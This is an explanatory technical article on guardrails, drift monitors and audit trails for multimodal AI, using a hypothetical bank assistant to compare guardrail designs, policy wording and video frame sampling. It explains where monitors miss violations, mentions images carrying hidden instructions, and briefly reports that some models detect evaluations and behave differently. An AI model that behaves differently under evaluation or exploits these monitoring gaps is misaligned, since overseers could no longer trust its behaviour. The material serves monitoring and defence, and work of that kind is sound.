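# Runtime guardrails, drift monitoring and audit trails for deployed multimodal AI systems

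## What guardrails, drift monitors and audit trails do in a deployed system

Organisations put guardrails, drift monitors and audit trails around an AI model once real people use it. A guardrail is a separate check, usually itself a model, that tests the system's inputs or outputs against a policy and allows, blocks or escalates them. A drift monitor measures whether the system, or how people use it, has changed since launch. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of technical events and human decisions, kept so that a reviewer can detect later changes to it. A multimodal system needs all three for more than one modality, or kind of content (text, images, audio and video).

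An imaginary bank's support assistant serves as the example here. It takes typed messages, photographs of documents, voice calls and short video clips, and it answers in text or speech. Real banks are moving toward similar systems. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* describes an assistant running on OpenAI models, due to reach 25,000 customers in early 2026, with voice-to-voice trials planned for later in the year. In Korea, KB Kookmin Bank is building a voice agent that shows the text of a call on the customer's phone during the call, according to the newspaper report *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁* (류, 2026). The company that develops such a model is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A bank that trained its own model would be both.

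### One request, from question to record

Suppose a 58-year-old customer sends a bank's AI assistant a photo of a pension statement and types, "Should I move this into the cautious fund?" Customers may ask the assistant anything, but the bank's policy forbids it to give personal investment advice.

The photograph and the message go first to an input guardrail, which returns a score for each policy. The guardrail blocks or escalates anything that scores above a threshold the bank has set. If the threshold is 0.7 and this request scores 0.4 on the advice policy, it passes. The guarded model, which talks to customers, then drafts an answer that accurately explains what the cautious fund holds, but adds that at 58 it would be sensible to move half the money. An output guardrail scores the draft at 0.9 and blocks it. The customer sees a standard reply offering an appointment with a human adviser.

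The system then records the time and channel, the versions of the model, prompt, guardrails and policy, both scores, the blocked draft and the reply that went out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario that shows why the version numbers matter. A bank's mortgage assistant recommends a product, the customer follows the guidance, and the underwriters later find the product unsuitable. The complaint surfaces months after launch. Investigators need to know which model version was serving that channel at the time, which prompt and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many deployments that evidence is spread across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads.

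For this reason, Ojewale and colleagues include approvals, waivers and limits on scope in the audit trail, alongside technical events. The term has an older and narrower meaning in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record from which a reviewer can reconstruct the activities around an operation, from its start to its result. A log of the pension request would meet that definition without naming the person who approved the model for pension questions.

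### Two policies and how an answer can break them

The bank's advice policy reads: "The assistant must not recommend that a customer buy, sell, hold or switch a particular investment or pension. It may explain what a product is, what it costs and what its risks are." Its card policy reads: "The assistant must not repeat a customer's card number, in writing or in speech, beyond the last four digits."

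The card policy has a basis in PCI DSS, the security standard for firms that handle payment cards. PCI SSC, the industry council that maintains the standard, explains in *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking* that screens and reports may display no more than the BIN (the leading digits that identify the card's issuer) and the last four digits, unless the firm has documented a business reason for showing more. The bank sets a tighter limit and also applies it to speech.

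| Modality | Breach of the advice policy | Breach of the card policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A customer types "Is it time to sell my tracker fund?" and the assistant answers that it is. | A customer pastes in a card number to ask why a payment failed, and the assistant quotes all the digits back. |
| Image | A customer photographs a list of funds with one circled and types "This one?" The assistant answers yes. | A customer sends a picture of a cracked card, and the assistant includes the number in its description of the damage. |
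| Audio | A caller asks which of two pensions to keep, and the assistant names one aloud. | A caller reads out a card number and the assistant reads it back as confirmation. |
| Video | A customer films an investment app while scrolling and asks aloud what to drop. The assistant picks a holding. | A card is visible for a second in a clip of a faulty cash machine, and the number ends up in the assistant's written summary. |

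The circled fund is a difficult case because the list of funds and the message "This one?" are each ordinary, so a guardrail that judged them separately would be unlikely to flag either. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a multimodal guardrail, cites earlier work on conversations whose harmful intent shows only when image and text are combined, or builds up over several turns.

Most voice systems produce a transcript as well as audio. With a service like KB Kookmin's, a card number that the caller speaks could therefore appear on a screen even if the assistant never says it. My Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools* notes that transcription also makes recordings easier to search, and that the text may be stored somewhere else. The bank therefore has to apply its card policy to transcripts as well as replies.

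General-purpose guardrails come with categories close to these policies. *Omni-UBench* (2026) is a benchmark of guardrails for text, image, audio, video and mixtures of them. Its basic prompt lists ten categories, including "Unlicensed Advice" and "Privacy Violation". These labels don't specify whether the last four digits are acceptable, or where explaining a fund becomes recommending it. A policy-conditioned guardrail receives the deployer's own policy as part of its input, so it can take the policy's wording on such points into account.

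A precisely worded policy may still be impossible to enforce exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Some policies easily meet this condition. For example, a few lines of code can enforce "no sixteen digits in a row in a typed reply". The bank's card policy is broader, since a reply could spell the number out in words. The proof gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well a guardrail performs in practice.

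### What can change after launch

Suppose the bank has tested all this and launched. The traffic is likely to change first. In March, as the British tax year nears its end, customers start asking where to put their savings. Engineers use the term "traffic drift" for a change over time in what users send, and it can do damage even when every component stays the same. Suppose the output guardrail has a recall of 95 per cent, meaning that it catches 95 per cent of the content that violates the policy. If the number of violating drafts rises from 200 to 1,000 a week, the guardrail lets through 50 a week instead of 10.

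Guardrail drift is a change over time in how accurately a guardrail applies the policy. For example, the supplier of the bank's speech recognition might release an update that transcribes "4929" as "four nine two nine". A card-number check that looks for numerals would then miss spoken numbers, so its recall would fall even though the check itself hadn't changed.

The guarded model can change too, most obviously when its provider replaces one version with another. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how the guarded model responds to the same inputs. The usual way to find it is with a probe, a fixed test input that the bank sends repeatedly to compare answers from different dates. One probe might be "I have £5,000 in savings. Should I buy shares?" In May the assistant might explain the risks and offer an adviser, but in June it might start answering "for most people, yes". A single odd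 answer is weak evidence of drift, because these models often answer the same question differently on the same day.

Sometimes only the written policy changes. Under *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms with the right permission may offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions about pensions and investments designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. The regime took effect on 6 April 2026, and banks are among the eligible firms. A bank that obtained permission might rewrite its advice policy to allow some of these suggestions. Its guardrail will keep blocking them until it is given the new wording, so its false-positive rate, the share of permitted content that it wrongly flags, will rise as soon as the policy changes. Other banks may keep the old policy for years. Panayi (2026), in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support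 as rules go live*, reported that only 19 firms were using the regulator's pre-application service in January.

The last component is the AI judge, a model that scores the assistant's answers so that staff do not have to read them all. If its scores fall, the assistant may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the judge rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items and labels never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels indicates that the judge has changed. The method identified judge drift in all 60 runs in which the judge's underlying model silently changed version. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed.

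*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" differently, for a judge that stays the same but loses agreement with human reviewers because users, policies or cases have changed. This would happen at the bank if it rewrote its advice policy to permit certain suggestions and the judge kept marking them as breaches. Frozen test items would not reveal the problem, because the judge would score them as before, but fresh human labels would. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that explains its recommendations to users, where people relabel about 300 new items every week to detect this kind of drift.

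### Why tests before launch are not enough

The bank's testers could not have observed any of these changes, which all happened later. Tests are limited even at launch, because most take place in controlled settings without the variety of real use, and one input can produce different outputs on different occasions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international assessment of AI risks.

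Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as starting when a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with a few hundred of the bank's customers would count. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, and sort it into six categories, shown here with a possible measurement at the bank for each.

| Category | What it asks | At the bank |
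|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Answers to the nightly probes about investments |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Delay that the output guardrail adds to a phone call |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand why the assistant declined to advise them |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Photographs that contain hidden instructions to the model |
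| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Full card numbers in stored transcripts |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who cannot afford an adviser end up with no help at all |

The categories and the accompanying list of problems came from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. For an early draft of the categories, the team also asked three language models to classify paper abstracts, telling them that about six categories should be enough. Staff then revised the draft and workshop participants vetted it, but the number six probably deserves little weight because the team had suggested it to the models.

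The team found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology were all "nascent". The two meanings of judge drift are a small example of the unsettled terminology. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The obstacles included the difficulty of detecting drift at all, logs scattered over distributed infrastructure, and a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with. The bank would soon run into that shortage. It can count the drafts its guardrail blocked, but to estimate how many breaches got through, someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the guardrail allowed.

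The document is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult. It includes no tests of any monitoring method, and its literature search ended in June 2025, before the 2026 work on judges and multimodal guardrails.

### From server monitoring to safety classifiers

Engineers were monitoring deployed software long before language models existed. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole cycle of writing and releasing software. MLOps later did the same for machine-learning models, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for generative systems. The older tools cover only a small part of what generative systems need. For example, a server monitor would have logged the blocked pension draft as a success, because the model produced it on time and without an error code.

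Judging an answer's content required a separate kind of component. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on AI agents, describes two widely used designs. Toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails let a developer specify a sequence of checks around each call to the model. Llama Guard is a dedicated model that classifies the content.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, combine all these practices in one piece of guidance for the payments industry. They advise firms to control what an AI system receives, filter what it produces, and validate it before and throughout deployment because it can drift. They also advise firms to log the system's actions so that they can hold a named person responsible and, where possible, audit the prompts and reasoning behind an output. The principles are advisory, but the card-security standard still applies to any AI system within its scope.

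Vendors now sell much of this as a suite. One vendor, Alice, says its WonderCheck product runs adversarial tests against live systems on a schedule or on demand, compares the results over time, and finds safe requests that a guardrail blocks and risky ones that it lets through. Customers can also test policy changes for WonderFence, a companion product, before applying them. Alice also promises easier documentation of test results for frameworks such as the EU AI Act. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe would also show who approved each change and why. Alice's description includes no detection or false-alarm rates, so a bank considering the suite would need to measure them on its own traffic.

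## Turning an organisation's policy into a guardrail

The bank's advice policy is a short English text, and the output guardrail has to score every drafted reply against it. Developers build such guardrails in three main ways, which differ most in what the bank must redo when its policy changes.

### Three designs and the cost of a policy change

The oldest design uses a fixed list of harm categories. The guardrail's developer writes the list, labels many examples with it, and trains a model to assign new items to the same categories. The bank then picks the categories closest to its policy and sets thresholds. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard has 14 categories and the image guardrail LlavaGuard has nine. A deployer can switch off a category, but adding one requires new labels and retraining. If the bank gained permission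 to offer targeted support, it could switch off a category such as "Unlicensed Advice" altogether, or accept false blocks until the developer retrained the model.

Alternatively, the bank can fine-tune a model on its own records. Staff label several thousand past replies as breaches or not, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model reproduces those labels. The examples replace the policy's wording, which need not appear anywhere. When the policy changes, staff have to correct the labels that are now wrong, collect examples of the new cases, and train and test the model again. Engineers at Uber tried this design for the company's customer-facing assistants. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Guardrail* that the fine-tuned classifier did well on assistants in its training data, but worse on new ones and whenever the scope of an assistant's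 job changed.

Piao and colleagues measured a similar effect on images. They used Google's Gemini to generate five policies, from very permissive to very strict, then trained a model on one at a time and tested it on all five. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that do violate the policy. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4. Accuracy on the most permissive policy fell from 47.5 to 40.7 per cent, while scores on the other three changed by less than four points. After fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, the model scored zero on the other four. That policy permits every image in the set, so every training example had the same correct answer. This result is a poor guide to fine-tuning in general, but a bank whose records contain hardly any breaches could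 have a similar problem.

Developers train a policy-conditioned guardrail on many different policies so that it learns to apply whichever one it is given. When its policy changes, the organisation edits the text and repeats its tests. It doesn't need to retrain the model, provided that the model actually follows the text.

### How Shieldstral turns a question into a score

In August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small policy-conditioned model. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of harms can be right for everyone, since the same content may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The model takes text and images but not audio or video. Mistral's documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists it as a public preview.

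Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, divide each request into three parts. For the pension reply in the bank example, they might be:

- **Instruction:** "Judge the assistant's reply to a bank customer. Apply a strict standard."
- **Question:** "Does the reply recommend that the customer buy, sell, hold or switch a particular investment or pension?"
- **Content:** the customer's message and the drafted reply.

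The model processes all three in one pass and produces a raw number, called a logit, for each word that could come next. The guardrail keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the logits are 2.7 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Then exp(2.7) is about 14.9 and exp(0.5) is about 1.6, so the score is 14.9 / 16.5, or 0.90. Calvi and colleagues flag anything above 0.5, and the bank's threshold of 0.7 would also block this reply. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.7 and 10.5 would give the same score. Each request answers one question, so the bank has to ask about card numbers in a separate request, which returns its own score.

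### Training on near misses

Calvi and colleagues train Shieldstral on the same text with different questions, because a model that had learned only to separate harmful text from harmless text would answer "yes" to almost any question about a harmful message. They start with public datasets. A message labelled violent gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a category it doesn't belong to.

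A language model then writes harder examples. It receives a harmless text, a target category and a similar "sibling" category. It rewrites the text to break the target policy but not the sibling policy, and writes a question about each. In one published example, the rewritten message suggests waiting until some people are asleep and setting the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to the sibling question. Because the same text has two labels, the guardrail can get both right only by using the question. At the bank, "Move it all into the cautious fund" would break a rule against recommending products, but not a rule against misquoting their charges.

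These generated pairs make up 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples. Calvi and colleagues tested the model on categories they had designed separately from the training ones. Trained on public data alone, the model had a precision of 90.8 per cent but a recall of only 46.0 per cent, for an F1 of 61.1. Adding the generated pairs raised recall to 95.0 per cent and F1 to 84.4, but precision fell to 75.9 per cent, so about a quarter of the model's flags were wrong.

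The team recovered the lost precision by merging checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. They blended the checkpoint trained on both kinds of data (weight 0.6), the one trained on public data alone (0.3) and a general instruction-following model (0.1). The method, spherical linear interpolation, moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line and needs no further training. Precision rose to 92.0 per cent and recall was 85.7, giving an F1 of 88.7. On Aegis v2, a conventional safety benchmark, the merged model scored 88.0, against 88.5 for the public-data checkpoint.

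On the final test set, written by different language models, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model nearly seven times its size that writes out its reasoning before answering, reached 94.1. Both would probably score lower on a bank's policies. The same team used the same pair-writing method for training and testing, and the test categories are general harms such as kidnapping, drug crime and identity theft, which are quite different from a rule about recommending pensions.

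### Why a new rule may not change the verdict

If the bank gets its permission and adds an exception for targeted support to the policy text, the guardrail may still block the newly permitted replies. This could happen if every recommendation in its training data was labelled "breach" regardless of the policy that came with it, because the model could have classified them all correctly from the content alone. *SingGuard* describes this as a shortcut between surface patterns and fixed labels, and warns that adding new policy text to the prompt does not guarantee a new judgement.

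Ordinary test scores can hide a guardrail's failure to adapt to different policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 265 images with seven or eight policy prompts each, so that nearly every image was permitted under some policies and forbidden under others. In its paired scoring, a guardrail earned credit only if it blocked an image under a policy that forbade it and passed the same image under one that allowed it. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail, had an F1 of 59.2 but scored 3.2 out of 100 on these pairs, and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6. An F1 near 60 is less impressive than it sounds, since a guardrail that blocked everything would get about 67 on a test in which half the items are breaches. That guardrail would score zero on the pairs because it would never pass an allowed image.

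Song and colleagues' own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, scored 72.1 on the pairs, while the best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 50.6. They trained their model on similar pairs and penalised it whenever its "unsafe" score under the forbidding policy did not exceed its score under the permitting policy by a set margin. When they removed the penalty but kept the extra examples, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so the extra data was not enough by itself.

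SingGuard, from Ant Group, applies the same idea to conversations with text and images. It edits the rules around a labelled item, for example by widening a rule, adding an exemption or requiring evidence of intent, and then relabels the item under the edited rules. It also shows the model the rules in different forms (the full list, a subset, a single rule or a reworded summary) so that the model can't rely on their order or titles.

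The test has 2,000 items in four equal groups. The table compares the general model Qwen3-VL-8B with SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one before answering.

| Effect of the new rules on the item | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden before and after | 0.524 | 0.758 |
| Permitted before and after | 0.944 | 0.916 |
| Forbidden, now permitted | 0.738 | 0.722 |
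| Permitted, now forbidden | 0.380 | 0.570 |
| Average | 0.6465 | 0.7415 |

SingGuard improved only on items that the guardrail should block. It was slightly worse than the general model at allowing items that a new exemption permits, and the bank would be adding an exemption. It also missed 43 per cent of newly forbidden items, so a bank that tightens its policy may need more than the new text. General models without this training also score higher when they are larger. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger version of the one in the table, averaged 0.6710, and Qwen3-32B-Thinking, which is large and also reasons before it answers, averaged 0.7085.

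It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. SingGuard's fast mode, which answers directly, averaged 0.7195, slightly less than its slow mode. Song and colleagues found the opposite with PolicyShiftGuard-7B, whose F1 was 12.3 points higher when they trained it to give short answers without reasoning.

### Business rules and image policies

Many company rules have nothing to do with harm in the usual sense. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held liable for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard harm category covers refunds. The paper's rules include "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days".

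To train a guardrail on rules like these, the team wrote about 500 by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations. Long policies are hard to label reliably, so the team had GPT-4o check each conversation against one rule at a time and counted it as a breach if it broke any rule. Human annotators reviewed 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6 per cent of the labels.

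The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. DynaGuard-8B, which handles only text, reached an F1 of 73.1, slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 70.1. WildGuard scored 20.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, although they averaged 80.0 and 72.1 on ordinary safety benchmarks. A vendor's score on harmful content is therefore poor evidence that its guardrail will enforce a bank's rules.

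Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model on safety data alone, and it scored 79.6 on WildGuard's safety test but 33.3 on business rules. Training on business rules alone gave 68.0 on safety and 75.4 on business rules. A mixture of the two, with twice as many examples in the first stage of training, gave 74.5 and 71.8, which is probably the best compromise for a bank that needs one guardrail for both jobs.

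Progress on image policies has been slower. Piao and colleagues trained their guardrail, SafeGuard-VL, in two stages. The model first learned to describe what is unsafe in about 100,000 images, without judging them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the correct verdict under a stated policy. Both stages together raised F1 from 41.7 to 72.2 on UnsafeBench, a test with one fixed policy.

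Following different policies proved much harder. On the team's five-policy test, a version with only the second stage scored 45.6, below the starting model's 48.7. After they trained it on pairs of images that differed only in the forbidden detail, such as a weapon edited into a camera, it scored 49.4. The test has only 62 pairs of images, so the 0.7-point gain over the starting model means little. Song and colleagues' results were similar, with the version without the edited pairs scoring 4.0 on their paired test.

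### Listing what the assistant may do

An organisation can also write its policy as a description of the assistant's job. For Persona Guardrail, Uber uses a language model to draft a list of "allowed intents", the kinds of request an assistant should handle, from the assistant's code, tools and product requirements. A second list contains forbidden intents, such as known attacks and, if the assistant's owner wishes, off-topic requests. A general model receives both lists with each message or reply and answers "allow" or "block". Uber chose this design partly because one model can serve many assistants and partly for speed.

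Pal and colleagues tested five ways of writing the policy. They built 2,180 labelled text messages for four assistants, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some are attacks, and others would be acceptable requests to a different assistant, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. The main comparison leaves out 180 messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one.

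| How the policy is written | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | Permitted messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic description of the assistant | 85.7% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed intents | 93.2% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, refined after a study of its errors | 95.9% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden intents | 71.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

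The forbidden list caught 87.2 per cent of attacks but very few out-of-scope messages, because nobody can list every topic outside a banking assistant's scope. With the refined allowed list, the banking assistant had the highest rate of wrong blocks of the four (6.4 per cent) and the lowest rate of attacks caught (93.4 per cent).

Pal and colleagues conclude that a forbidden list does not usefully complement an allowed one. The raw counts make this less clear-cut than the accuracy figures suggest. Adding the forbidden list cut missed violations from 47 to 20 but raised wrong blocks from 36 to 82. A bank might accept annoying two customers to stop one piece of forbidden advice, but half the test messages are violations, far more than a bank would see. If one message in a hundred were a violation, adding the forbidden list would wrongly block about 450 more messages in every 10,000 and catch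 about three more violations. At that rate, the allowed list alone looks like the better choice, although Uber's production policies contain both kinds of list.

A more basic limitation of the test set is that Pal and colleagues based every label on the same allowed list that the guardrail receives. The results therefore measure how faithfully the model applies the list, but not whether the list is any good. If the bank left reporting a death off the list, the test would count blocking a bereaved customer's request as a success. The method also favours the allowed list in the comparison, because a guardrail with only a generic description has to guess at a boundary that the others have in writing. This must account for some of the gap between 57.3 and 93.5 per cent.

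The team checked that the refined list had not simply been fitted to particular messages. The original list scored 92.4 per cent on one half of the data, and a list refined on that half scored 96.0 per cent on the other. But both halves came from the same generators and the same definition of what is allowed, so to test the list itself, the bank would need real requests, labelled by staff who know what customers should be able to do and have not seen the list. Uber's live results are more encouraging on this point. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent and wrongly allows less than 2 per cent across various assistants.

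Only the policy's owner can decide whether the guardrail should block the 180 mixed messages, in which a customer might ask for a balance and a share tip in the same sentence. The guardrail blocked 92.2 per cent of them. For the same guardrail behaviour, the overall false-positive rate is 3.6 per cent if the policy says to block such messages and 17.1 per cent if it says to let them through.

### From a vague sentence to a testable rule

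Suppose the first draft of the bank's advice policy had been "The assistant must not give personal investment advice." Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the reply "the tracker is the better deal" breaks this rule. *SingGuard* lists ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting rules among the causes of inconsistent verdicts, so the bank has to settle such disagreements before it can blame the guardrail.

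A useful format for a policy is a definition followed by safe and unsafe examples. The policies in the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* use this format. One forbids images that show a person's passport, driving licence or full card number without consent. It gives a properly redacted document as a safe example and a readable passport as an unsafe one.

Song and colleagues add another useful technique, which is to separate facts from verdicts. They had three models record observable facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and then applied each policy to those facts with a few lines of code. The bank can write its rule in the same way, as two questions of fact and a way to combine them:

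> A reply breaks this rule if (a) it refers to a particular investment or pension, by name or by pointing to something the customer has shown or mentioned, and (b) it states or implies that the customer should buy, sell, hold or switch it. One such sentence makes the whole reply a breach. The reply may explain what a product is, what it costs and what its risks are, and may offer an appointment with an adviser.

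The borderline examples then show how to apply the two questions.

| Drafted reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Investing usually suits money you won't need for five years." | Allow | It refers to no particular product. |
| "Of your two funds, the tracker has the lower charges." | Allow | It compares a fact and leaves the choice open. |
| "Of your two funds, the tracker is the better deal." | Block | "Better" implies which one to choose. |
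| "At 58 it would be sensible to move half the money." | Block | The money is in the pension that the customer photographed. |
| "Yes", after a photograph of a circled fund and the question "Should I buy this one?" | Block | The photograph identifies the fund and the question supplies the action. |
| "I can't advise you, but most people would keep that pension." | Block | The disclaimer does not cancel the implied recommendation. |

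Before using the rule, the bank can have two staff members apply it separately to the same few dozen replies. While building their dataset, Hoover and colleagues similarly compared automatic labels with human judgement on 40 examples at a time. They removed ambiguous policies and revised the labelling prompt, and needed four rounds to pass 90 per cent agreement.

If the bank later gets permission for targeted support, it can test the new wording with pairs like those Song and colleagues used. "People in your position could consider our cautious fund" should fail under the old rule and might pass under the new one, and the guardrail gets credit only if both verdicts are right. The test replies should differ from the examples in the policy text, because otherwise the guardrail could pass the test by matching replies to those examples.

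## Checking images, audio and video

Shieldstral accepts only text and images, so a bank that chose it would need another way to check phone calls and video clips. The bank could either convert them into text or still frames and check each piece separately, or use a single model that accepts text, images, audio and video and returns one verdict.

Conversion is easier to start with because text and image guardrails already exist. Speech recognition turns a call into a transcript for a text guardrail, and software pulls frames from a clip for an image guardrail. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a real-time video editor, outlines a typical version in which the service samples frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video, runs a safety classifier on them, and optionally uses text recognition to find private text. If the classifier flags any frame, the service blocks the video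 or sends it to a person. The bank could enforce its card policy on clips similarly, using text recognition and a few lines of code that count digits.

### What transcripts and still frames lose

A transcript records the words of a call but not the tone, the speaker's voice or the background sound. Suppose a customer asks to withdraw her pension while someone else in the room tells her what to say. If the speech recognition misses the second voice, the text guardrail receives what looks like an ordinary request.

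*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 10,000 clips focused on what transcripts leave out, including gunfire and screams, cloned celebrity voices, and cases in which the voice makes the words unacceptable, such as sexual content in a child's voice. Its guardrail transcribes speech and also runs a second detector directly on the waveform, the raw sound signal. Each part produces its own scores, which a rule can combine, for example by blocking a clip only if the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" both exceed their thresholds.

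Across seven test sets, this two-part guardrail averaged 87.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.0 for Gemini 3, which judged the audio directly. On speech with risky voices, the guardrail scored 83.2 per cent and Gemini 3 scored 35.7. The guardrail had an advantage there because Kang and colleagues trained the detector on the benchmark's own categories and kept only unsafe clips that an ordinary transcript check had failed to flag. On an audio test that others had built, the scores were 91.3 and 90.0. The bank could therefore keep its transcript check and add a detector for the few sounds that matter to it, such as a second voice, provided it can find enough recordings to train one.

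Checking a video as separate still frames loses its motion and the order of events. Three stills of a person climbing over a railing could also come from a clip of the person climbing back to safety. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* that a check that scores frames separately and pools the results can't distinguish a clip from a shuffled copy of it.

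An image classifier that checks frames one at a time can miss harmful content even when it examines nearly every frame. In tests on generated video, one such classifier let through an average of 9.4 harmful frames per video, while a model that read short runs of frames as clips let through 0.9. Seeing the frames in order probably explains only part of the gap. The image classifier may be a weaker model, and the video model was also one of five signals used to define which content counted as harmful, which may have favored it.

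Separate checks also miss meaning that arises only from a combination of inputs. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide. The bank's circled fund is a similar case, though converting speech to text does not have to lose the combined meaning. If a customer photographs the list and asks aloud "This one?", the bank can send the transcript and the photograph together to a guardrail that reads text and images.

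### A card on screen for two seconds

Suppose a customer sends a 60-second clip of a faulty cash machine, and a bank card is readable for two seconds of it. The guardrail takes one frame every *s* seconds, starting at a random moment within the first interval. With *s* = 5, a frame lands in the two-second window for two-fifths of the possible starting moments, so the guardrail misses the card 60 per cent of the time. In general, for a violation that lasts *d* seconds:

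chance of a miss = 1 − d/s if s is greater than d, and zero otherwise

| Interval between frames | Frames to check | Chance of missing the card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 0% |
| 3 seconds | 20 | 33% |
| 5 seconds | 12 | 60% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 90% |

Three frames from the beginning, middle and end would therefore be nearly useless for this purpose. The table is also optimistic because it treats every frame in the window as legible. If the card is in focus for only half a second, sampling once a second misses it half the time.

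A guardrail can also miss text in video if the resolution is too low. GuardReasoner-Omni, a recent guardrail for all four modalities, was trained on one video frame per second, with each frame limited to 50,176 pixels, the size of a 224-by-224 square. At that size, a card number would probably be unreadable unless the card filled most of the picture. The limit for still images was 32 times higher. The bank might do better to run text recognition on full-size frames and use the general video model only for assessing what is happening.

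In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to divide a video into events and took one frame from each, instead of sampling at fixed intervals. The network's F1 for dividing 74 test videos into events was 94.6, compared with 87.8 for a general shot-change detector. This method should work well for a fight that breaks out halfway through a clip. A card that passes through one continuous shot may not count as a separate event, so the bank would still need to sample at fixed intervals for its card policy.

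### Training GuardReasoner-Omni

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent example of the single-model design. The guardrail has 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, both built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. It reads a user's request and an assistant's reply, writes out its reasoning, and labels each "harmful" or "unharmful".

The team collected 181,000 labelled samples from public safety datasets in all four modalities. Larger "teacher" models wrote step-by-step reasons for each label. Qwen3.5-397B handled text, images and video, and an older Qwen model handled the items it refused. Mimo-v2.5 handled audio. The teachers received the correct labels with instructions not to mention them. Another model checked whether the reasons were consistent, complete and faithful to the input, and the teacher revised any that failed. The team discarded samples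 that still had errors after three attempts.

The teachers wrote each explanation to fit a known answer, and the guardrail learned to reproduce these explanations and their labels in the first stage of training. A fluent explanation from the guardrail is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on hard cases. The partly trained guardrail answered every training item eight times, and the team kept only the items with both right and wrong answers. The guardrail then generated eight new answers to each of these, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 0.5 for the correct label on the request and 0.5 for the correct label on the reply, but 0 overall if it broke the required format.

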